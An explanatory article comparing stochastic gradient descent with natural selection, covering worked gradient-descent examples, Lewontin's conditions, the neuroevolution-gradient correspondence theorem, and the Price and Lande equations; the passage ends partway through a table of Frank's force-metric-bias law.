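# Is stochastic gradient descent a form of Darwinian selection?

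## What are gradient descent and natural selection, and why are they compared?

Engineers use stochastic gradient descent (SGD) to train almost all neural networks, including the language models behind chatbots. SGD changes the numbers inside a network in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the network's error on a random sample of data. Natural selection is the process by which variants that survive and reproduce better than others become more common, so long as their offspring resemble them. Charles Darwin put it forward in 1859 to explain why living things suit their surroundings.

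Gradient descent and natural selection both produce complex, capable things through many small changes, without planning ahead. The eye evolved without a designer, and engineers don't specify how a chatbot's billions of numbers should fit together. Some writers therefore use evolution as an analogy for AI training, while others say that training is natural selection. The difference matters because several well-known warnings about AI rely on premises from biology.

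### Gradient descent with two parameters

A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. A straight line is a much simpler formula, with only two. Google's teaching page *Linear regression* uses one to predict a car's fuel economy from its weight: miles per gallon equals *w* times the weight in thousands of pounds, plus *b*. The loss, which training tries to reduce, measures how wrong the line is, often as the average of the squared errors. On Google's made-up data, the lowest loss any line can reach is 5.54, at *w* = −5.44 and *b* = 35.94. That line predicts about 5.4 fewer miles per gallon for every extra thousand pounds.

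One step is easy to do by hand. Start with both parameters at zero and take two cars, one of 3,000 pounds that does 20 miles per gallon and one of 4,000 pounds that does 15. The line predicts zero for both, so the loss is (20² + 15²)/2, or 312.5. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per parameter, and each slope gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly while the other stayed put. Here the slopes are −120 for *w* and −35 for *b*, which means that raising either one lowers the loss. The step moves each parameter against its slope, and the learning rate sets how far. With a learning rate of 0.01, *w* goes to 1.2 and *b* to 0.35, and the loss on these two cars falls to about 177. In symbols,

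$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L_B(\theta_t)$$

where θ stands for all the parameters together, η for the learning rate, and *L_B* for the loss on the sample *B*.

The step raised *w*, even though the best value of *w* is well below zero. The gradient gives only the slope at the current point, so *w* first rises and only later falls. This is what people mean when they say that gradient descent has no foresight.

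The two cars are the mini-batch, the random sample from which the training program computes one step. If the first car were replaced with a 2,000-pound one that does 25 miles per gallon, the slopes would become −110 and −40, and the step would go somewhere slightly different. This randomness is why the method is called "stochastic". The main reason for sampling, according to Freiberger's *Maths in a minute* (2024), is speed, because a full pass over a huge dataset before every step would take far too long. The randomness can also help, since a step in an odd direction may knock the parameters out of a shallow dip in the loss where descent on the full dataset would get stuck. The loss surface for Google's line is a single bowl with no such dips, but a neural network's loss surface may have them.

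Real training runs the same loop on a larger scale. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) trains language models of 30 million to 600 million parameters, which is small by current standards, and each step uses a mini-batch of 2²⁰ (about a million) tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Instead of the bare formula above, engineers usually use refinements such as AdamW and Muon, which reshape the gradient before taking the step. AdamW is still the usual choice for most production fine-tuning, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which puts typical learning rates for pretraining between 0.0001 and 0.0003.

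Pretraining is the long first phase, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model attempts tasks, a grader or a program scores the attempts, and an algorithm, commonly PPO or GRPO, uses the scores to compute a gradient that makes the better-scoring kinds of output more probable. As in pretraining, the network changes by a gradient step, and all the attempts contribute to one update of one set of parameters. From the outside, reinforcement learning still looks more like selection than pretraining does, because only some of the many attempts earn a reward.

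### Natural selection in three conditions

Most people in this debate use a definition of natural selection from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's scheme to three conditions: individuals in a population differ from one another (variation), the different types survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness), and parents and offspring are correlated in how much each contributes to later generations (heredity). While all three hold, the population will evolve.

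The wording of the heredity condition needs a small correction, because offspring must inherit the trait but need not inherit the advantage it gave their parents. Godfrey-Smith (2007) gives an example in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*. Suppose tall individuals leave more offspring than short ones in one generation, and height runs in families, but in the next generation height makes no difference to success. The population has still become taller. Lewontin's own later version of the condition requires only that offspring resemble their parents.

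These conditions don't require genes, so cultural inheritance would satisfy them. They also don't require a struggle over scarce resources. Lewontin points out that selection occurs between two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use, provided that one divides faster. The conditions don't require organisms either. Lewontin describes test-tube experiments by Sol Spiegelman and colleagues on RNA, a molecule that copies itself in the presence of the right enzyme. Copying mistakes produced a mutant that resisted an inhibiting chemical. With the chemical present, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1, while without it both doubled every minute. At those rates, a mutant that started out equal in number to the original would outnumber it by more than a thousand to one after 41 minutes in the chemical.

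Those copying mistakes are mutations. Selection alone can only change the proportions of types that already exist, so it depends on mutation for anything new. In the textbook picture, mutation is blind, meaning that a change is no more likely to arise because it would help. But Lewontin's conditions don't include blindness, and Godfrey-Smith explicitly declines to add it.

Fitness is harder to define than the other terms. If the word meant the number of offspring an organism actually leaves, then "the fittest leave the most offspring" would be true by definition and would explain nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness*, philosophers commonly avoid this problem by treating fitness as a propensity, meaning the reproductive success expected of an organism of that sort in that environment, even if chance leads to a different result. Computer scientists often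 use the same word for a fixed score that a program is designed to increase, such as the loss with its sign reversed. Such a score depends only on the candidate being scored, whereas Lewontin notes that biological fitness commonly depends on what the rest of the population is like.

Genetic drift is random change in a population's make-up that is not due to differences in fitness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* recounts the usual illustration, in which a blindfolded person draws coloured balls from an urn. Suppose the urn is large and half the balls are red and half white. A draw of four will be all one colour one time in eight. If those four then stock the next urn, the other colour is gone for good, even though the balls were drawn without regard to colour. A draw of a thousand would be close to half and half, so drift is strongest in small populations. Philosophers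 still argue over exactly how to define drift, but the core idea of sampling without regard to the differences between the things sampled is fairly stable. Mini-batches are also random samples, and small ones are noisier than large ones, so it is easy to see why people compare mini-batch sampling to drift.

### The comparison from Butler to Buckman

The idea that machines evolve is older than the computer. In 1863 the English novelist Samuel Butler, under the name Cellarius, published a letter called *Darwin Among the Machines* in The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. The letter describes the watch as a descendant of the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, and proposes that usefulness to people has done among machines what natural selection does among animals and plants. Butler expected machines to end up supreme and called for their immediate destruction. The comparison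 was awkward from the start, because people choose which machines to make, and machines, as the letter grants, depend on people to reproduce.

Butler wrote about successive generations of machines, whereas the modern comparison concerns a single training run. In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, the AI researcher Jacob Buckman argues that "learning" is the wrong analogy for training. A language model needs far more text than any person reads in a lifetime. Teaching it a new skill by further training takes a large dataset, while a person might need only a handful of examples, and the new training can ruin an old skill, which seldom happens to people. Buckman suggests that these differences make sense if gradient descent corresponds to human evolution, which slowly stored ancestral experience in DNA. Human learning then corresponds to in-context learning, a trained model's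 ability to pick up a task from the text it is given without any change to its parameters.

This is a good analogy for some purposes. It makes the complaint that networks need too much data seem rather unfair, since a child's brain is also the product of a very long process of adjustment. But the essay's title is stronger than its content. Buckman presents the idea as an analogy and expects something better to replace it. Buckman also notes, as a point against it, that language models already have more parameters than human DNA has room for, and that a model at the start of a conversation is far more capable than a newborn. Most of the evidence also concerns each process's role as a slow phase that sets up a fast one, and one could accept all of it without believing that anything inside a training run reproduces. Buckman does, however, make a further, mathematical claim in a footnote, that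 under a handful of assumptions evolution in the limit is gradient descent.

Other writers use the vocabulary of selection more freely. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) calls gradient descent a "selective force" acting on the random starting weights of a single network, which make up the population. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) classes SGD as cumulative selection on the parameters and discusses the objection that the gradient biases the variation. *Evolution-Inspired Sample Competition for Deep Neural Network Optimization* (2026) likens lowering a network's loss to raising a population's fitness, but treats the lack of competition in ordinary training as a gap and proposes making training examples compete. *The Universe Learning Itself* (2025) makes the comparison in the other direction, describing natural selection as an early learning algorithm. It is hard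 to say whether these writers agree, because each uses "selection" to mean something different.

### Mathematics, kind and consequences

Separating three questions clears up much of the confusion. The first is whether the two processes follow the same mathematics. The second is whether they are the same kind of process. The third is whether they have the same consequences, so that we can learn something about trained networks from what biologists know about evolved creatures.

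*Direct From Darwin* (2026) lists several theorems connecting natural selection and gradient descent, including a 2021 result that random mutation of a network's weights approximates gradient descent with Gaussian noise. It also describes a general law due to Frank, under which natural selection and SGD share one form. In both, the change in the parameters is a force, stretched or shrunk in different directions, plus a bias and some noise. But the law also covers Newton's method, a technique for calculating solutions that nobody considers Darwinian, and Bayesian updating, a rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. The shared form is therefore too general to show by itself that SGD and natural selection are the same kind of process.

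A cleaner example comes from physics, where a weight bobbing on a spring and a current in a simple electrical circuit obey the same equation, with charge in place of position and inductance in place of mass. The Feynman Lectures on Physics' *Linear Systems and Review* explains how engineers could use this to test a car's suspension by building a circuit and turning dials. Whatever follows from the equation is true of both systems, but only while the equation holds for both, because they are still physically different. A spring breaks if it is pulled too hard, for example, and the circuit equation doesn't predict that.

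So when two systems share an equation, some conclusions about one also hold for the other and some may not, and each has to be checked against the assumptions behind the equation. The suspension example also shows that conclusions can carry over between very different kinds of things. A worry about AI that depends only on strong optimisation against a flawed score might therefore apply to SGD even if SGD isn't Darwinian at all.

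Even if SGD and natural selection are the same kind of process, they may not have the same consequences. Dan Hendrycks has argued that competition among AI systems will favour selfish ones, but his argument is about selection between whole systems in the market, not the steps of SGD. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's minimal conditions for natural selection. They still reject the inference that it will produce selfish systems, because selection by people who want docile machines is closer to domestication than to life in the wild. Selection can produce docility, as it does when a breeder keeps only the gentlest dogs.

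## When does mutating a single network amount to gradient descent?

Randomly mutating a network can have the same effect as gradient descent if the mutations are small enough and the loss is a fixed function of the parameters. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2021), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved this for the simplest kind of neuroevolution, which trains a network by randomly changing its parameters and keeping or dropping each change according to performance, without computing a gradient. The proof concerns one network at a time, and the match with plain gradient descent appears only in the average over many runs, so it doesn't establish that training is evolution, although people sometimes cite it as proof of that.

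### Mutate, test, keep or discard

Write *x* for the list of parameters and *U*(*x*) for the loss. The program adds a random number to every parameter, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and variance σ², so that σ is the typical size of a mutation. It then computes the loss of the mutated network and compares it with the old loss. If the loss has not gone up, the program keeps the mutant. If the loss has gone up by Δ*U*, the program keeps the mutant with probability e^(−βΔ*U*) and otherwise goes back to the old network. In one formula, the chance of keeping a mutation is

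$$\min\left(1,\; e^{-\beta\,\Delta U}\right)$$

The number β sets how strictly the program rejects harmful mutations. At β = 0 it keeps every mutation, and the parameters wander at random. As β grows, it keeps harmful mutations less often, and at β = ∞ it keeps none of them. This is the Metropolis rule, which physicists have used since the 1950s to simulate molecules. In their version *U* is energy and β is the inverse of temperature, so a colder system moves to a higher energy less often.

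Suppose a network has a single parameter *x* and the loss *U* = *x*²/2, which is lowest at *x* = 0. It starts at *x* = 1, with β = 10 and σ = 0.01. A mutation of −0.01 lowers the loss, so the program always keeps it. A mutation of +0.01 raises the loss by about 0.01, and the program keeps it about 90% of the time. If both mutations are equally likely, *x* changes by about −0.0005 per mutation on average. The program never measures the slope, but on a steeper slope it would reject more of the positive mutations, and the average change would be larger.

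### From rejected mutations to a gradient

To turn this into a proof for any number of parameters, Whitelam and colleagues follow a probability instead of a single run. Let *P*(*x*, *t*) be the probability that a run has parameters *x* after *t* steps. It rises when runs arrive at *x* from elsewhere and falls when runs leave:

$$\frac{\partial P(x,t)}{\partial t} = \int d\epsilon\,\big[P(x-\epsilon,t)\,W_\epsilon(x-\epsilon) - P(x,t)\,W_\epsilon(x)\big]$$

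Here *W*_ε(*x*) is the chance of proposing the mutation ε at *x* multiplied by the chance of keeping it. This is the master equation, and it is exact bookkeeping apart from treating the steps as continuous time. The approximation comes next. If the mutations are small, one can expand the equation in powers of ε and drop everything beyond the second order, which leaves

$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial t} \approx -\sum_i \frac{\partial}{\partial x_i}\big(A_i P\big) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial^2}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\big(B_{ij}P\big)$$

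Only *A* and *B* now depend on the details of the procedure. *A*_i is the average change in parameter *i* per step, counting a rejected mutation as no change. *B*_ij is the average product of the changes in parameters *i* and *j*, and it measures how fast separate runs spread apart.

*A* can be worked out with a symmetry argument. Every mutation ε has an opposite, −ε, which is equally likely. For small mutations, one of the two goes uphill and the other downhill. If the program kept both, they would cancel and the average change would be zero. But it rejects the uphill one a fraction βε·∇*U* of the time, approximately, so the pair no longer cancels. Averaging over all the pairs gives

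$$A_i = -\frac{\beta\sigma^2}{2}\,\frac{\partial U}{\partial x_i}, \qquad B_{ij} = \begin{cases}\sigma^2 & i=j\\ 0 & i\neq j\end{cases}$$

The factor of one half is there because only half of all mutations go uphill. With these values, the equation for *P* describes the same process as

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = -\frac{\beta\sigma^2}{2}\,\frac{\partial U}{\partial x_i} + \xi_i(t)$$

where ξ is random noise with variance σ² per step, independent for each parameter. The first term is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. An equation of this form is a Langevin equation, which physicists use for a particle that a force pulls one way while the surrounding fluid knocks it about. They call the first term "drift". This is unfortunate here, because the biologist's genetic drift is random and corresponds, if anything, to the second term.

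The mathematics predates its application to neural networks. Gelfand and Mitter (1990) proved in *On Sampling Methods and Annealing Algorithms* that a Metropolis process that changes one randomly chosen coordinate at a time converges to a Langevin process as the steps shrink. Their proof assumes that the gradient of the loss stays below some limit and does not change too abruptly. Even *x*²/2 breaks the first condition, because its slope grows without limit as *x* moves away from zero, but this hardly matters while *x* stays in a limited range.

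They also studied the "heat bath" rule, which keeps even a harmless mutation only half the time. It leads to the same Langevin process at half the speed. In *Universality of the Langevin diffusion as scaling limit*, Choi (2019) added a process that speeds up downhill moves instead of rejecting uphill ones, and showed that it has the same limit, as does any blend of it with Metropolis. So quite a few ways of favouring downhill moves would produce the gradient, not only the precise Metropolis formula.

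### One noisy run and the average of many

In the one-parameter example, the drift term is 10 × 0.01² / 2 × 1, or 0.0005 per step, while the noise is about 0.01 per step. The noise is twenty times larger, so a single step says almost nothing about which way is downhill. But the drift always points the same way, so it adds up in proportion to the number of steps, whereas random movements partly cancel and add up only in proportion to its square root. After 100 steps the drift has moved *x* by about 0.05 and the noise by about 0.1. They draw level at 0.2 after 400 steps, and only after that does the drift dominate. (The slope flattens a little as *x* falls, so the true figure for the drift at 400 steps is nearer 0.18.)

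Averaging over many runs from the same starting point reduces the noise much faster. With 10,000 runs, the noise in the average after one step is 0.0001, a fifth of the drift. At finite β, neuroevolution is equivalent to gradient descent in the sense that the average network moves down the gradient, even though each individual network moves erratically.

At finite β, smaller mutations don't make a single run smoother. They slow the drift and the noise together, because both terms depend on σ². If σ were ten times smaller, the drift would need 40,000 steps to equal the noise, and the two would still become equal at 0.2. To make the path smoother, one has to raise β.

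A run at finite β also never settles, whereas gradient descent in the example would go to zero and stay there. Whitelam and colleagues note that the chance of finding a run at *x* eventually becomes proportional to e^(−β*U*(*x*)), which in the example is a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.32. The average of *x* over many runs goes to zero, but the average loss levels off at 0.05 because most runs are on one side of the minimum or the other. They also state that the average loss falls as it would under gradient descent, but at finite β this is a good approximation only while the slope is steep.

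A similar limit applies to the average parameters. If the loss surface is a simple bowl, the average slope over all the runs equals the slope at their average position, so the average follows gradient descent exactly. Neural networks have more complicated loss surfaces. If half the runs end up in one valley and half in another, their average lies on the ridge between the valleys and may be a bad network that no run ever produced. The equivalence is therefore most reliable while the runs are still close together.

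### Keeping only harmless mutations

The derivation above breaks down at β = ∞, since it assumed that βε·∇*U* is small. Whitelam and colleagues treat this case separately. It is arguably the more natural one for training a network, because there is usually no reason to keep a mutation that makes the network worse. The result is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \zeta(t) - \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\;\frac{\nabla U}{\lVert \nabla U \rVert}$$

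where the noise ζ now has variance σ²/2 for each parameter. The average movement still points down the gradient, but its length no longer depends on how steep the slope is. The program checks only whether the loss has gone up, so a cliff and a gentle incline have the same effect on what it keeps. The paper calls this clipped gradient descent, after a trick that engineers use to stop a very steep gradient from causing an enormous step.

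In the example, the program now rejects half of the mutations, and the other half move *x* towards zero by about 0.008 on average. That gives a drift of about 0.004 per step, eight times the earlier figure, against noise of about 0.007. The accumulated drift matches the accumulated noise within a few steps. With many parameters the advantage is much smaller, because they share the same total movement. For a related Metropolis method, *Diffusion Limit For The Random Walk Metropolis Algorithm Out Of stationarity* (2014) finds that the number of steps needed grows in proportion to the number of dimensions.

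Smaller mutations do help at β = ∞. At each step, the drift is proportional to σ and the variance of the noise to σ², so the noise accumulated over a given distance shrinks with σ. As σ approaches zero, a single run follows the gradient smoothly, so there is no need to average over runs.

### Simulations on small networks

Whitelam and colleagues tested the theory on networks that learn to reproduce a sine wave. The first had 90 parameters, and its loss was the average squared error at 1,000 points. They kept only mutations that did not raise the loss, with a σ of about 0.0000025, and compared the results with the matching form of gradient descent from the same starting weights. Single runs fluctuated around the gradient-descent path, and the average of 1,000 runs lay close to it, with some discrepancy in the largest weights. When they compared all the weights, each run had gone through ten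 million proposed mutations, and gradient descent had taken a million steps.

The proof does not depend on the network's architecture, so they repeated the test on a deep network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters. The average of 100 runs was essentially the same network that gradient descent produced. They also tried β = 1,000 on a shallow network with 768 parameters. Single runs at that setting looked very little like gradient descent, as the theory predicts, and the resemblance appeared only in the average of 1,000 runs.

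Neuroevolution stops matching gradient descent if the mutations are too large. The two methods diverged when the deep network's mutations were a thousand times larger than those that gave a close match. Averaging over more runs can't fix this, because the average converges to something other than gradient descent. With somewhat oversized mutations, neuroevolution may still learn by a different route, but with very large ones it stops learning. No one can say in advance how small the mutations must be, since this probably depends on the network and the task. In practice, one has to rerun the program with smaller mutations and check whether the results stay the same after rescaling time.

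These checks of the mathematics are convincing, but they are on toy problems, and in all of them the loss was an exact function of the parameters, as the proof requires. SGD doesn't meet this condition, because its loss changes with every mini-batch. In the theorem, the noise comes from the mutations, not from sampling the data, and is the same size in every direction. If the program compared parent and mutant on different mini-batches, a worse mutant could score better by luck, and the proof doesn't cover that. So the theorem connects mutation to gradient descent with added noise, which is close to SGD but not the same.

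### Evolution without a population

The paper acknowledges that "a population of individuals is not required". The 1,000 runs in its simulations are not a population in Darwin's sense, because they never interact and a good run doesn't displace a bad one. The researchers could have done them one after another on the same computer. They averaged the results afterwards to compare them with the theory.

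With a single network, evolution is reduced to a parent and one mutant, and the program keeps one of the two. This process has variation and a sort of inheritance, because a mutant's parameters are nearly the same as its parent's. It also has selection, if choosing between two candidates counts. But no type becomes more common over time, because the program keeps only one network at a time. The process is much like adjusting a recipe slightly each week and going back to the old version whenever the new one tastes worse.

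In *Direct From Darwin*, the philosopher Daniel Grimmer objects to the acceptance rule. Grimmer considers the theorem mathematically sound and useful to engineers, since it explains why neuroevolution can perform about as well as methods that compute gradients, but calls it "scientifically inert" for evolutionary biologists. The Metropolis rule and the "evolutionary temperature" come from statistical physics, and Grimmer argues that no biologist should model genetic drift as heat. Grimmer's own model starts instead from a population that reproduces and mutates.

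The objection is fair to the paper as written, but population genetics has a rule that can replace Metropolis. Suppose mutations are so rare that each one either dies out or takes over the whole population before the next appears. Then nearly all individuals are identical most of the time, and a single genotype can stand for the population. Paixão, Sudholt and colleagues (2015), in *First Steps Towards a Runtime Comparison of Natural and Artificial Evolution*, turn this regime into an algorithm that looks very like the one above: mutate, then accept or reject. Here "accept" means that the descendants of one mutant have replaced everyone else. Motoo Kimura worked out the probability of this for a population of *N* individuals:

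$$p = \frac{1-e^{-2s}}{1-e^{-2Ns}}$$

where *s* is the mutant's advantage in fitness. In a population of 1,000, a mutant with an advantage of 0.01 takes over about 2% of the time and a neutral one 0.1% of the time. A mutant with a disadvantage of 0.01 practically never does. The Metropolis rule would accept both of the first two every time. Real selection throws away most improvements, simply because a new mutant starts as a single individual and can easily die without offspring.

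The gradient survives this change of rule. Otwinowski and LaMont (2019), in *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection*, take the case in which a beneficial mutant takes over with probability 2*s* and a harmful one never does. They find that the expected change in the population's type is

$$E(\Delta x) = \Sigma_m \nabla f$$

where *f* is fitness and Σ_m describes how much mutations vary in each direction. Harmful mutations never succeed here, just as at β = ∞, and yet the length of the step does depend on the slope. This is because a mutant's chance of taking over is proportional to its advantage, whereas the β = ∞ program treats a tiny improvement and a large one alike.

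This difference can greatly affect how long the search takes. On one artificial problem with strings of bits, Paixão and colleagues proved that the biological rule almost certainly finds the best solution in manageable (polynomial) time, because it favours the steepest route. An algorithm that keeps any mutant no worse than its parent needs exponential time on average.

Even the temperature has a biological counterpart. Khatri and Goldstein (2015), in *A coarse-grained biophysical model of sequence evolution*, derive a Langevin equation for a population with rare mutations, as part of a theory of how new species form:

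$$\frac{d\xi_i}{dt} = 2N_e\,\mu\,\frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial \xi_i} + \eta_i(t)$$

In this equation ξ is a list of traits, μ is both the mutation rate and the variance of the noise, and *N*_e is the effective population size. Φ is fitness plus a bonus for traits that many different gene sequences can produce. μ corresponds to σ² in the neural-network equation, and 4*N*_e corresponds to β. *Mount Fuji’s stubby peak* gives 2*N*_e instead, and the factor depends on details such as whether organisms carry one or two copies of each gene. Either way, the smaller the population, the more it behaves like a hot system, with chance overriding selection more often.

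Grimmer is therefore right that Whitelam and colleagues did not derive their rule from biology, but others have reached much the same equation from biological assumptions. On this reading of the theorem, though, each accepted mutation stands for a takeover of a population over many generations of births and deaths, none of which occur in the computer program.

Biological fitness also need not be a fixed score like a loss. *Evolution of discrete populations and the canonical diffusion of adaptive dynamics* (Champagnat and Lambert, 2007) starts with individual births, deaths and competition, then makes mutations first rare and then small. The result is again movement along a gradient plus genetic drift. But the gradient is of a mutant's chance of taking over from the current residents, so the landscape can change as the population changes. Matching gradient descent on a fixed loss requires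 assuming that the landscape stays the same.

### What follows for gradient training

*Beyond Backpropagation* (2026) proposes a Monte Carlo method for training deep networks and shows that, for small perturbations, the average accepted mutation points down the gradient. From this it concludes that backpropagation, the standard way to compute a network's gradient, can be regarded as a special form of mutation and selection. The two do agree in the limit of small perturbations, but backpropagation computes the direction without proposing or rejecting any mutants.

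The theorem implies that if a claim depends only on the path the parameters take, and it holds for gradient descent with small steps, it should also hold for small-mutation neuroevolution, at least while the runs stay close together. Whitelam and colleagues apply this reasoning to how well the trained networks handle new data. The theorem doesn't support claims that depend on rivals competing or copies multiplying, because its proof includes neither.

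For engineers, this is mainly useful for descending a gradient they cannot compute. *Training neural networks using Metropolis Monte Carlo and an adaptive variant* (2022) tests this with the strict rule that rejects every harmful mutation. The method trained a fully connected network about as well with roughly a million parameters as with roughly a hundred. It also trained simple recurrent networks, which feed their output back in as input, when the gradients were too small or too large for the usual methods. Heterogeneity, or differences between the parts of a network, limited the method, but a variant that adapts its mutations was considerably more efficient.

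## Does a whole evolving population follow a gradient?

Over one generation, the average traits of an evolving population move roughly up a gradient of fitness, and they move further if the population is more varied. Unlike the theorem about mutating a single network, this result concerns individuals that reproduce at different rates. It starts from an identity that George Price published in 1970. The identity holds for any population, but deriving a gradient from it requires some assumptions.

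### The Price equation

Suppose a population contains several types. Type *i* makes up a share *q*_i of the population and has a trait, such as height, with the value *z*_i. One generation later, its offspring make up a share *q*′_i. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, defines the type's fitness as the ratio of the two shares, *w*_i = *q*′_i/*q*_i. A type with a fitness of 1.5 increases its share by half. Because the shares add up to 1 in both generations, the population's average fitness is always 1.

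The offspring may also differ from their parents, by Δ*z*_i on average. The change in the population's average trait is then

$$\Delta\bar z = \sum_i q_i w_i\,(z_i+\Delta z_i) - \sum_i q_i z_i = \mathrm{Cov}(w,z) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

The covariance comes from the parts of the sums without Δ*z*, which give the average of *wz* minus the average of *z*. Since *w* averages 1, this equals the average of *wz* minus the product of the averages of *w* and *z*, which is the definition of their covariance. Biologists call this the selection term, and it is positive if types with more of the trait tend to be fitter. The other term, the transmission term, is the average difference in the trait between offspring and parents, weighted by the parents' fitness.

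Suppose a population has equal numbers of three types, with traits of 0, 1 and 2, whose members leave 1, 2 and 3 offspring respectively. The average trait starts at 1. Out of every six offspring, one has a trait of 0, two have 1 and three have 2, so the new average is 8/6, or 1.33. The equation gives the same result. Dividing the numbers of offspring by their average gives relative fitnesses of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, so relative fitness rises by 1/2 for each unit of the trait. The variance of the trait is 2/3. A covariance always equals the variance times the slope of the best-fitting straight line, so here it is 2/3 × 1/2, or 1/3, which is how far the average moved.

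The offspring in this example are exact copies of their parents, so the transmission term is zero. If every offspring were a third of a unit below its parent, the transmission term would be −1/3 and the average would stay at 1, even though selection was just as strong.

Fitness doesn't have to follow a straight line. Suppose the three types left 1, 3 and 1 offspring instead. The best-fitting line would be flat and the average would not change, even though selection would increase the middle type from a third of the population to three fifths. The equation gives only the change in the average, and the slope and the variance are enough to calculate that, however badly the line fits.

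Some biologists find the equation empty because it is just bookkeeping. Gardner reports that van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer's explanation that the team will win "by scoring more goals than the other team". Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to know exactly this, and that the equation is useful because it defines selection in general. Both sides seem to be right, since the equation is a good definition but can't be used to forecast anything, because one has to know how many offspring each individual left before filling it in.

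*Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* notes that the covariance may be different in the next generation. If the three types in the example keep leaving 1, 2 and 3 offspring, the second step is only 0.24, because selection has reduced the variance to 5/9 and the slope of relative fitness has fallen to 3/7. Working this out requires the whole distribution of types, not just the average. According to Rice (2008), in *A stochastic version of the Price equation*, a simple remedy for a continuous trait is to assume that it follows a bell curve, which is fully described by its mean and variance.

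### Variance as a learning rate

In the 1970s the biologist Russell Lande turned the selection term into a gradient:

$$\Delta\bar z = G\,\nabla \ln \bar W$$

Here *z̄* is a list of the population's average traits, and *W̄* is its average fitness, measured in offspring rather than relative shares. The gradient gives the rate at which the logarithm of average fitness would rise if each average trait increased slightly. *Selection and the direction of phenotypic evolution* describes *G* as a matrix with the heritable variance of each trait on the diagonal and the heritable covariances between traits elsewhere.

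Vanchurin (2026), in *Geometric framework for biological evolution*, derives the equation from two assumptions. The first is that offspring resemble their parents on average, which removes the transmission term. The second is that fitness changes roughly linearly with the traits over the range found in the population. The covariance is then the variance times the slope of fitness, divided by average fitness. The logarithm comes from this division, which makes one extra offspring a bigger advantage when the average is two than when it is twenty.

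If the traits follow a bell curve, the straight line isn't needed. *Direct From Darwin* points out that the population then follows the gradient of a smoothed landscape, in which the fitness at each point is averaged over the spread of the population. A widely spread population therefore passes over small bumps that would trap a narrow one. Many evolution strategies rely on the same smoothing. They try random perturbations of one parameter vector and move it towards those that scored well.

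Lande's equation has the same form as a step of gradient descent, except that fitness goes up instead of loss going down. *G* takes the place of the learning rate. With one trait, doubling its variance doubles the step. With several traits, *G* is a preconditioner, a matrix that stretches or shrinks the step by different amounts in different directions. The population doesn't move in any direction in which it has no variation, however steep the slope.

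A preconditioner can also change the direction of the step. Suppose that two traits each have a variance of 1 and a covariance of −0.8, so that individuals with more of one usually have less of the other. If the gradient is 0.1 for the first trait and 0.2 for the second, the first trait changes by 0.1 − 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.06. It falls even though selection favours more of it, because selection on the second trait lowers it by more than direct selection raises it. Fitness still rises overall, since a covariance matrix can turn a small step away from the steepest direction but can't turn it downhill. Something like this happens in the wild. *Selection and the direction of phenotypic evolution* notes that traits often fail to evolve, or evolve in the opposite direction to the one predicted, because of correlations with other traits that nobody measured.

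*G* also makes the predicted change independent of the units of measurement. If a biologist switches from metres to centimetres, a variance in height becomes 10,000 times larger and the gradient 100 times smaller, so the equation predicts the same real change. With plain gradient descent and a fixed learning rate, the switch would make the real step 10,000 times smaller. Otwinowski and LaMont describe selection as following the "natural gradient", which is the steepest direction when distance is measured by how much the mix of types has changed. SGD follows the ordinary gradient, so in this respect a population resembles a more sophisticated optimiser than SGD.

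It isn't clear which optimiser an evolving population most resembles. Vanchurin argues that this depends on how the population's covariance relates to the noise in its evolution. One relation would give SGD, another natural gradient descent, and one in between something like Adam, on which AdamW is based. Biologists have measured covariances extensively but, according to Vanchurin, have never directly measured the noise.

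Another difference is that engineers choose the learning rate, whereas *G* results from the population's history. Selection uses up variance, as in the example with three types, and mutation slowly replaces it. When the variance is zero, selection can't change the population. According to *Variation in mutational (co)variances*, *G* can't be stable over tens to hundreds of generations even without selection, because mutation and drift change its orientation unpredictably. Lande's equation therefore predicts change over one generation, and using it over a thousand requires predicting *G* as well.

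### Frank's law and what it leaves open

The biologist Steven Frank goes further and puts selection and most learning algorithms into one formula. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes any update as

$$\Delta\theta = Mf + b + \xi$$

The "force" *f* pushes towards better performance, the "metric" *M* rescales that push, the "bias" *b* covers systematic changes from other causes, and ξ is noise. Frank gets *Mf* from Price's selection term, where *M* is the covariance matrix of the traits and *f* contains the slopes of fitness on those traits. The transmission term becomes *b*, and Frank adds the noise, which isn't in the Price equation.

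Frank extends this formula from populations to algorithms that train a single network by letting the population shrink towards a point. The slopes then become ordinary gradients. No variation is left, so *M* is no longer a covariance but whatever matrix the algorithm uses to rescale its steps. The formula's terms for each method are as follows, where performance is the loss with its sign reversed.

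| Method | Metric *M* | Force *f* | Bias *b* | Noise ξ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Covariance matrix of the traits | Slopes of fitness on the traits | Systematic differences between parents and offspring | Chance effects such as drift |
| SGD | The learning rate, the same in every direction | Gradient of performance on all the data | None | Error from sampling a mini-batch |
| Newton's method | Inverse of the curvature | Gradient of performance | None | None |
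| Adam | The learning rate divided by the recent size of each parameter's gradient | Current gradient | A push from past gradients, rescaled by *M* | Error from sampling a mini-batch |

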